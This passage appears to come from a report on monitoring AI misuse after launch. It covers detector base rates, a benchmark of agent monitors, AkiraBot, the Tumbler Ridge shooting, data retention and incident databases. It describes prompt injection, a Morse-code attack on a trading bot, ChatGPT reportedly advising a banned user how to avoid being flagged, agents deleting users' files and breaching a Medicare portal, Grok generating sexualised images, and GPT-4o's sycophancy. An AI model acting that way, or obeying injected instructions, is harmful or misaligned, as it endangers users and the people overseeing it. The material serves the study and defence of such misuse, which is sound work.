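A case can also start outside the provider's own systems. Anthropic takes leads from intelligence partners and public sources. For Inkwell's maker, the most useful lead would probably come from the bank, which gets the complaints.

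Providers can also look for patterns without reading individual conversations. In a privacy-preserving summary, a model describes each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar descriptions, and an analyst sees only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio system works roughly like this. These summaries are good for finding spam. An analyst at Inkwell, for example, might see a surge in letters about gardening subscriptions and ask for an investigation. The minimum size protects privacy, but it also hides anything that only one or two people are doing, such as a lone user planning a murder.

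### Fifty thousand false alarms

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, or share of accounts that are malicious, is then one in 100,000. A detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others, which would be impressive for software that has to infer intent from text. It flags 99 malicious accounts and about 50,000 innocent ones, so a flagged account has only about a one-in-500 chance of being malicious.

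If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged account, checking them all takes about 8,350 hours, more than four years of one person's work. Improving the detector enough to avoid this is hard, because for half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100,000, about 1/500 of its current rate.

A second signal of a different kind helps much more. Suppose the provider also checks whether an account shares a payment card or network address with an account it has already banned. This is true of 80% of malicious accounts and 1% of innocent ones. If the two signals are independent, meaning that an innocent account that triggers one is no more likely than any other innocent account to trigger the other, and likewise for malicious accounts, the provider can multiply their effects:

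odds that the account is malicious = (100 ÷ 9,999,900) × (0.99 ÷ 0.005) × (0.80 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.16

That is about one malicious account for every six innocent ones. One reviewer would need less than three weeks to check all the accounts that trigger both signals.

The improvement depends heavily on the two signals being independent. If the second signal came from another classifier reading the same text, that classifier would probably also flag a crime novelist whom the first had wrongly flagged. The last row of the table assumes that this second classifier also catches 80% of the attackers, but wrongly flags 20% of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged.

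| Rule for flagging an account | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Both signals, independent | 79 | 500 | 14% |
| Both signals, with overlapping mistakes | 79 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Requiring both signals also misses 20 attackers whom the first detector caught. The provider should therefore use the second signal to decide which accounts to review first, without treating the rest as cleared.

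False alarms are often triggered by work that resembles an attack. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its automated safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and customers who lose access by mistake can appeal. On a large service, even a small error rate can lead to many appeals.

### Flagging requests that the model refuses

Agents make monitoring harder because a single task can involve dozens of messages and several sources of instructions. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on a collection of about 6,200 agent transcripts published in October 2026. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, as the missile builders in Yemen did. In others, an outsider uses prompt injection, hiding a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such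 as an email.

Most earlier benchmarks measured only whether a monitor flags a harmful transcript. Pramod and colleagues also measured when the monitor flags it. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 counts as well timed. A flag before message 25 interrupts an agent that has not yet committed to anything harmful, and one after message 68 comes too late to keep the data from the attacker.

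Pramod and colleagues set the monitors' thresholds to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Most monitors then caught 78% to 96% of the split-up attacks, but only 14% to 50% of these attacks were first flagged at the right time. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

How well a monitor detected prompt injection depended heavily on what it was told to judge. One monitor read the whole conversation, judged the intent behind it, and scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. That monitor was designed to catch users with bad intentions, and it missed attacks in which the user was innocent. When Pramod and colleagues gave the same model the same conversation but asked it to judge only the agent's current action, it scored 0.985.

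The test of refusals is the most relevant to ordinary users. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to some point, then had the agent refuse to continue. On most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies even when the agent refused at the first harmful step and so had done nothing wrong. Flagging a user whose request the model was about to refuse adds little immediate protection, but it could interrupt the user's work or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

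Whether it is a mistake to flag a refused request depends on the monitor's purpose. Pramod and colleagues count such a flag as a false alarm, which makes sense if the monitor is meant to stop an agent before it does damage. But a refused request may be useful to an investigator looking for attackers. Anthropic discovered the chikungunya platform by investigating requests that a classifier had already blocked. Most people whom a model refuses are not running such an operation, though, so a refusal is better used as one signal among several than as grounds for action by itself.

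The percentages may not carry over to a real service. A single AI model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well monitors catch someone who is trying to evade them. Its limit of 10% false alarms is also far too high for a large provider. On the service with 10 million accounts, a detector with that false alarm rate would flag a million innocent ones.

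### Four months of spam

Monitoring can also miss an attacker for months, even when the type of abuse is familiar. *AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that posted advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites for a dubious service that promised to raise their search rankings. The bot targeted more than 420,000 sites and spammed at least 80,000.

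The bot copied text from each site and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a template for a sales message. The model wrote a version that mentioned what the business did. Since every message was different, spam filters that look for repeated text had little to detect. The bot also rotated the web addresses it advertised, used proxy servers to hide where its traffic came from, and got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

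The logs SentinelLABS recovered cover about four months, from September 2024 to January 2025. Other files suggest the bot was active until the report came out in April 2025, so it may have used OpenAI's API for around seven months. OpenAI disabled the API key involved and thanked SentinelOne for sharing its research, but did not say whether its own systems had detected the bot.

The requests would have looked harmless. The bot's prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that wrote marketing messages, which is a legitimate use of a language model. The volume was also unremarkable, at about 3,500 messages a day if the bot wrote one for every target over four months. OpenAI could not see the CAPTCHAs or know that the recipients had never asked to hear from the sender.

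OpenAI could have looked across requests, though. All the versions of the bot that SentinelLABS found used one of two API keys, so the same template must have arrived repeatedly with a different business filled in. Honest marketing agencies do something similar, so OpenAI might have had to ask the customer who was receiving the messages. OpenAI had been dealing with spammers since GPT-3, so it could easily have foreseen this kind of abuse before launch and needed monitoring only to find this particular spammer.

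### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, who died at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not tell them because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold at the time.

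Detection had worked, but deciding what to do next was hard. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, cites the same newspaper's reporting that some of the safety staff wanted the police to be told. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled it, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested this allegation.

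OpenAI has since changed its criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today, so by its later standard it already had enough evidence. The old threshold was a poor one for this purpose because someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter to the town in April for not alerting the authorities.

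Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The province argues in its filing that one phone call to the police could have prevented it, but that depends on what the police would have found and what they could lawfully have done. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss similar claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation.

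Referring every such account to the police would bring back the base-rate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, that five of their owners will go on to attack someone, and that the police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. Referring every account would prevent one attack a year, but the police would also investigate 9,995 people who were never going to attack anyone. Many of them would be writers, frightened teenagers or people with intrusive thoughts.

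That is a good argument against automatic referral, but a weak one against referring the few cases that worry trained reviewers after they have read the conversations. The reviewers' concern is a second signal, fairly independent of the classifier's if they know things about violent behaviour that the classifier doesn't capture. If the reports of the internal debate are right, OpenAI had such a signal in June 2025.

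After the ban, the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of the attacker's chat history, told Vennavally-Rao that both accounts were far more disturbing than the public had known. According to his report, the attacker told ChatGPT about the earlier ban, and ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged the material and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. ChatGPT refused some later requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. On the day of the shooting, the attacker asked about the timing of past school attacks.

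OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, somebody failed to act on another warning; otherwise, the company needs better classifiers or better ways to link accounts. Its developers could have tested part of this long before by having a tester pose as a banned user and ask the model how to stay unnoticed.

The case also shows that a ban can do little about some kinds of misuse. Spammers lose money when their accounts are banned, but a potentially violent person loses only access to a chatbot. The provider can then no longer monitor someone it already considered dangerous, and that person can return with a clean record.

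Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI faces such decisions. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but gives no count of cases the company itself referred to the police. Publishing that number, with the share of referrals that turned out to be justified, would make it much easier to judge where the threshold should be.

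### What the provider can't see

OpenAI at least knew which ChatGPT account it was dealing with. When a model runs inside another company's product, as Inkwell does on the dating site, the provider may know only which company is using the model, not which of its users.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that represents one end user without revealing a name or email address. OpenAI can then trace abuse to that user and block only that person. Without identifiers, it may have to suspend the customer entirely. But the identifiers are optional and the customer assigns them, so a reseller could make abuse harder to trace by giving the same person a new code every day.

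When someone steals an API key, their requests appear to come from a customer the provider has good reason to trust. The provider might notice if a hospital's account suddenly started generating malware at 3 a.m., but it would need a record of how the hospital normally uses the account. OpenAI asks customers to revoke exposed keys promptly, but they can do so only if they know about the theft.

Attackers also do part of their work with other models, where the provider can't see it. The Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister seems to have been part of an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned most of this from status reports that one user asked ChatGPT to edit.

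The provider also cannot see harm that happens offline, such as a pensioner paying a fraudster, unless the police, a bank, a journalist or the victim reports it.

### Zero data retention and privacy

Some customers, such as banks and law firms, may need zero data retention to meet their own obligations. Under this arrangement, OpenAI keeps none of their content except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The provider can still check each request as it arrives, and OpenAI can stop a suspicious answer halfway through. But once an exchange is gone, no one can compare it with later ones, so tasks split across requests, and other patterns that span them, become very hard to find.

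Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its strongest models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero retention with older models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to spot without a history of normal behaviour. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, customers who won't let Amazon share data with a model's developer can't use certain models, including Fable 5.

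Even 30 days is short for some kinds of misuse. AkiraBot ran for at least four months, and an investigator with a month of logs would have seen only the latest part. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows the company to keep data longer for a safety investigation, but someone has to suspect misuse first.

Many businesses objected to Anthropic's new rule, particularly in regulated industries, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since looked for a compromise. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, and *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. The customer stores the data itself, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the key. Automated systems search for patterns across requests. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type of activity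 and its severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to restrict access.

Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers hold the data, and it sends flags directly to them. Anthropic says none of its employees has to review the flags. It planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it has let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention, though its real-time classifiers still check their requests.

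This arrangement should work well for a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it would work badly if the customer were the attacker. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers used zero data retention, and its developers did not want to hear that their customers were doing something dangerous. OpenAI's version is somewhat safer in this respect because OpenAI also gets a signal. Both systems depend heavily on how carefully the provider chooses which customers may keep their own records.

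The privacy objection applies well beyond banks. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and thoughts they have told no one else. To find 100 malicious accounts, a provider has to search the conversations of 10 million people. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A dishonest employee could misuse the stored conversations, thieves could steal them, and governments could demand them. Wider monitoring could even make people less safe if somebody with violent thoughts stops looking for help for fear of a police visit.

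Providers reply that they can limit who reads what. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets authorised employees read flagged exchanges only on secure workstations and with a manager's approval. It exempts customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" from human review. Providers can also delete data quickly, leave most of the reading to software, and keep the strictest rules for their most dangerous models, as Anthropic does.

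These are decent replies to worries about curious employees and large stores of old conversations. They are less convincing on false alarms, because a program that can close someone's account or set off a police inquiry can do real damage even if no human reads the conversation. Ordinary users also have much less bargaining power than a bank, and the customer-held storage is for businesses. Automated searches for a short list of very severe harms seem worth the loss of privacy, if a person checks the result before anything serious happens to the user. Searching everyone's conversations for anything that breaks a rule is much harder to justify.

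### Models that nobody can watch

People can download an open-weight model and run it privately on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. The developer therefore has to settle many questions before release that it could otherwise leave partly to monitoring, including what happens when someone trains the model to be more dangerous.

OpenAI tried to answer that question before it released its two gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It fine-tuned (further trained) the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text.

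The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than open-weight models that anyone could already download. OpenAI treated these results as part of the case for releasing the models.

This was a much better test than checking whether the original model refused dangerous requests. It also used OpenAI's own training expertise, which few attackers could match in 2025. But it measured only what fine-tuning could achieve with that year's methods and tools. If someone later finds a better training method or connects the model to better tools, OpenAI can rerun the test and learn that the risk has grown, but it can't withdraw the model.

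## What incident databases can and cannot show

When people run a model where its developer can't monitor it, public reports may be the only evidence of harm. Several organisations collect such reports in incident databases, which cover every kind of AI system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists some uses for these databases, including preventing repeat incidents, noticing new risks and helping insurers estimate costs. The databases are badly suited to measuring how much pre-launch testing misses because of the way events get into them.

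### How an event becomes an entry

Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID), working mostly from news articles. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. The harm must also be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI.

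A newspaper story about Inkwell's forged email in the custody dispute would pass this test. The 3,000 fake letters to the planning office would probably be recorded as one entry, because editors can treat a campaign with the same people and purpose as a single incident. If Inkwell left out a "not" but the patient noticed and ignored the advice, editors would usually call it an "issue", their term for a hazard that has not yet led to a harmful event. A fake bank letter that Inkwell's own testers produced before launch would not count as an incident.

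Editors keep reports separate from incidents. If the victim of the forged email sues a year later, the editors attach the new report to the existing entry. They can link a similar event involving the same system to the earlier one as a "variant". They also label who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and what technology was involved. They often use "reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles because they record what sources claim without judging whether it is true.

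The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of its AI incident tracking. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor then classifies each article individually and gives the event the most common label. Another model uses three articles to write the event's summary and labels, then compares the event with the ten most similar existing entries to determine whether to merge it with any of them.

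The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. The custody lawsuit would therefore probably produce a second entry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that articles often appear months or years after an incident. The monitor can also list the same event twice in one day. On December 4, 2026, it had two entries, under different titles, for a fall in the price of Bitcoin. Both were listed as hazards because investors feared that AI might one day break the encryption that protects Bitcoin.

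The monitor labels many public statements as hazards. That week's hazards included a speech by the head of MI6 and a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress. The monitor also labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident, although bank staff and police stopped the victim from losing any money.

### Counts and trends

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) and the February and August 2026 editions of the series list the entries added since then. The figure for February to April comes from the gap in numbering between editions.

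| Period | New AIID entries |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

Part of the increase in the last row reflects how the entries were collected. Of the 148 entries, 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Without them, the rise from the previous quarter would be 22% instead of 36%. The batch also includes much older events, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as measures of how often harm happens.

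Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that counts for past years also change. A difference between the 2024 and 2025 counts therefore partly reflects the extra time editors have had to search for events from 2024.

The OECD's monitor is much larger. In spring 2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries described harm that could happen but had not. The total reached about 17,600 in mid-September and 19,660 in early December, a rise of about 25 entries a day. But journalists are also writing far more about AI of every kind, and the OECD says that incidents and hazards have fallen over the longer term as a share of all AI news.

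The mix of reported harms has changed too. Time magazine found that AIID reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Only an enormous change in press habits could produce the whole shift, so these counts are decent evidence that deepfakes have become a common problem, but they are poor evidence of the exact rate.

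### A list of risks is not a list of events

Unlike these databases, the MIT AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of risks from papers and other documents. Slattery and colleagues, who built it, coded each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The first version, in 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. They coded 65% as arising after deployment and 10% before it, and the rest had no clear timing.

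The code records when a risk is expected to arise, not when a developer could discover it, so this is not evidence that monitoring finds six times as many problems as testing. For example, a tester could have generated a fake bank letter with Inkwell long before its release, even though a fraudster could send one only afterward.

The number of risks also depends on what people choose to write about. If twenty papers describe an AI-designed plague and one describes a dropped "not", the plague can appear twenty times even if it has never happened. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate project that uses language models to apply MIT's categories to AIID entries. Those entries concern reported events, but the tracker can be no more representative than the AIID.

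### Why incident counts can't compare testing with monitoring

Suppose people use AI a billion times in one year and the press reports 100 incidents. The next year, they use it three billion times and the press reports 200. Reported incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from one in 10 million uses to one in 15 million.

Aviation can make this correction by measuring deaths per passenger mile, which the AI Incident Database's introduction says have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody has a total for AI use comparable to passenger miles. Some companies publish their number of users, but no one counts every request to every model, and people who run downloaded models on their own computers don't report their use. It also isn't clear what to count, since an agent that works all night and a chatbot that corrects one comma could each be a single "use".

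Knowing total use would still leave a problem, because:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

In the example, the counts would be the same whether AI had become a third less harmful per use or had stayed just as harmful while the share of harms that reach the press fell from 10% to 6.7%.

That share varies widely by type of harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that tangible harm is easier to detect than intangible harm. For example, the news will cover a robotaxi in a flooded river but not a man's gradual falling-out with his brother over messages Inkwell improved. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language stories to be overrepresented, and warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure.

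The worst problem for comparing testing with monitoring is that harms prevented before launch leave no entry. One developer might find 95 of its product's 100 serious problems before launch, while another finds only 20 of 100. Even if every remaining problem hurts someone and reaches the press, the database gets 85 entries, all for problems discovered after launch, and none for the 115 that testing caught. Working safeguards often leave no entry either. If a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down, AIID editors usually don't count it even as a near miss.

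To judge whether someone could have found a harm sooner, a researcher also needs to know what the developer tested and what it expected. None of the AIID's four core fields (developer, deployer, harmed party and system) records this. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures. This is a sensible start, but even a perfect match would show only what a company chose to publish. Inkwell's team, for example, had written down the risk of forged emails, but nobody outside the company would know that.

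### Would a reasonable test have found it?

The databases are more useful for studying individual cases. The table below sorts six cases by why the harm came to light late: rarity, aggregate harm, adaptation, or a developer that missed or accepted the problem before launch. Neither database uses these categories, so the classifications are the author's.

| Case | Main reason for late discovery | Would a reasonable test have found it? |
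|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts abuse, 2016 | Missed before launch | Very probably |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people, 2025–26 | Missed or accepted before launch | Yes, within minutes |
| Meta's support bot reportedly helps people take over Instagram accounts, 2026 | Missed before launch | Probably |
| Pricing software allegedly helps California petrol stations coordinate prices, from 2022 | Aggregate harm | Partly |
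| Google's Android alerts reportedly underestimate a major earthquake in Turkey, 2023 | Rare event | Partly |
| A Grok-linked trading bot reportedly gives away $200,000 in tokens after a prompt in Morse code, 2026 | Possibly adaptation | Probably |

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, wrote that Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested it. The company already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Lee wrote that a coordinated group had exploited a vulnerability, which he called a "critical oversight". He didn't describe the vulnerability, but press reports said that users could tell Tay to repeat their words.

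A few testers told to make Tay say something racist would very probably have succeeded. The coordinated group that did it needed less than a day and had no inside knowledge of the filters, so its coordination doesn't make Tay a clear case of adaptation. XiaoIce's forty million users may have made Microsoft too confident. Those users had different habits and were on different platforms, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what strangers on Twitter would do.

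The Grok case is clearer. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social platform X. After an update in late December 2025, users asked it to undress women and children in photographs, and it often complied in public. Time cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes.

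A tester could have found this before the update with one photograph of a clothed colleague who had agreed to the test. Apps that "undress" people had existed for years, so the demand was already known. A more specific warning came in August 2025, when Weatherbed reported in The Verge that Grok's video tool had depicted Taylor Swift topless without being asked for nudity. Heavy use was needed only to learn how many images people would make.

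It is less clear whether xAI failed to notice the risk or decided to accept it. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features. If xAI already knew about the risk, more testing would not have helped, because somebody would still have had to act on the result.

The petrol stations are a better example of a harm that ordinary testing misses. Each suggested price could look reasonable on its own, and the alleged coordination would show only when someone compared many stations. A developer could still have simulated a town in which every station used the software. Google could also have replayed recordings of past earthquakes, but very few large ones have happened in places with many Android phones.

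Disguising an instruction in code, as the trading bot's attacker did, is an old trick that a red team could have tried. The entry's title doesn't show whether the attacker was trying to get around a filter they had already encountered. Databases often leave this out, so adaptation is hard to identify. The table also doesn't show that testing could have prevented most AI harms, because well-known cases like Grok tend to be the ones where the mistake was obvious.

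### OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents

A company's own incident reports can include events that a news monitor has no way of finding, along with technical details that only the company has. Fortune reported that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The company also controls when incidents are disclosed. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, so a researcher counting public incidents in July would have missed it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The count of 19 is also hard to interpret without knowing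 how many tasks the agents carried out and how OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Company threat reports have the same weakness.

Agents make it harder to separate harm before launch from harm after it. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an OpenAI evaluation harmed an outside company. Editors of the AI Incident Database normally leave out failures that stay inside testing, but this one spread beyond it. A developer that tests a powerful agent needs a threat model for the test as well as for the release.

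### Reports from users

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which people who use a particular AI system, or live with its effects, report bad experiences with it directly to an administrator, such as the developer, a hospital that uses the system or an independent body. The administrator combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern appears.

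Dai and colleagues take the US system for reporting vaccine side effects as their model. A single case of heart inflammation proves little, but health officials can compare the number of reports with the number they would normally expect, which is how they noticed a raised rate of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. AI providers know how often people use their products, so a reporting scheme run with their help could include the usage data that incident databases lack. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

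Many users complain on social media instead of reporting to an incident database. This worked for GPT-4o's sycophancy because the flattery affected so many people and made for funny posts. An AI medical scribe that sometimes gets the timing of one drug wrong would be much less likely to go viral, though it could do more damage.

A formal scheme would help with the scribe, but it still depends on people recognising that something went wrong and that AI was involved, a fact the Chinese dating studio hid from its customers. Reports can also increase after a news story, so a sudden rise is a reason to investigate before concluding that the system has got worse.

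### Harms described on Reddit

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 that complained of harm from AI. The model then summarised these posts and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

This turned up harms that expert lists tend to miss, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. It also showed that posts about agents that took drastic actions or caused security problems rose steeply in early 2026, as new agents became widely available. One user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Such an incident is unlikely to make the news, whereas the AIID has an entry for an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta.

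The total of 575,000 is much too high to be a count of harms. Rowe and colleagues included fears as well as experiences, and 45% of the posts involved general user frustration. When they checked 50 of the posts the model selected, only 35 were about harm from AI. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 are not about harm from AI.

The model also missed some relevant posts. Rowe and colleagues report that it found 97% of those in their test sample, but the model had selected half the posts in that sample and only about a tenth of the posts in the full collection. The reported figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts they checked was a mistake. If the same share of all rejected posts were mistakes, the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80% of them. One mistake is far too few for a firm estimate, but the calculation shows how a balanced test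 sample can overstate the share of relevant posts a model finds when such posts are uncommon.

Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than the public, so Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as partial signals of what is going wrong. The rise in posts about runaway agents would have given a developer good reason to check its own logs, where it could see how often agents really deleted people's files.

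## When a developer must look again

If the logs confirm that agents delete people's files, the developer should correct the error in its threat model as well as fix the agent. The team may have assumed that agents would ask before deleting anything. Any other judgement that rests on the same assumption is also doubtful.

### From a finding to a decision

Inkwell's fraudster requests letters from gardening clubs and adds the bank's name himself. The team should first record this finding, the evidence for it and the assumption it contradicts. The old entry for bank fraud assumed that a fraudster needed Inkwell to write the bank's name, which the filter would catch. A team without such an entry would probably just close his accounts. That may be common, since most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

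Next, the team revises its estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds 30 accounts with the same pattern, each requesting 40 letters a week. If one letter in 200 persuades someone to pay $500, victims lose $3,000 a week, or about $156,000 a year. Each victim loses about what the team expected, so the team changes only its estimate of likelihood.

The team then retests the filter with 500 newly written disguised requests, and it stops 15. The team has four options. It can narrow access by limiting how many payment demands a new account can write, though this would annoy small businesses chasing unpaid invoices. It can patch the filter so that it compares letters across an account. It can roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but no earlier version of Inkwell would have stopped these letters. Or it can accept the risk and write down why.

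The team chooses the patch, which stops 400 of the 500 requests. This would reduce victims' losses to about $32,000 a year if the fraudsters didn't adapt, but they will. The team therefore accepts the remaining risk for a month and then repeats the test with new disguises.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that developers have to correct a deployed system quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. The first fix will therefore usually be a filter, a limit or a changed instruction, and the developer may need a more thorough fix later.

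### What should trigger a new assessment

| Trigger | Example | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | Inkwell learns to imitate voices | Which harms are possible |
| New tool or user group | Inkwell can send emails, or schools start using it | How much work an attacker has left, or who could get hurt |
| Broken safeguard | Somebody publishes a working jailbreak | How long it takes to get a harmful answer |
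| Incident | A forged email appears in a custody dispute | How likely the harm is |
| Elapsed time | Six months pass without an obvious problem | Anything nobody has checked |

Developers can easily miss a new user group because the product may not have changed, as Zoom discovered when schools began using it. Reviewing the threat model after a set time is a useful backstop because the other triggers work only if somebody notices them. A model can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound on what people may get out of it.

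Assessing too often also has a drawback. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

Developers should choose most triggers before launch, because a team that has just released a product has a strong incentive to dismiss each bad report as a one-off. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, staff who justify accepting a model's risk also write down foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. This is a good practice that much smaller companies could also adopt.

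### A safety case that can change

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below some level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

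The developer first hires red teamers to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long they take. It pays them well for succeeding and makes sure they own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer a smooth launch. It tests account bans separately. During the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their recorded total for each ban they would have received.

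The developer then turns this time into an estimate of harm:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

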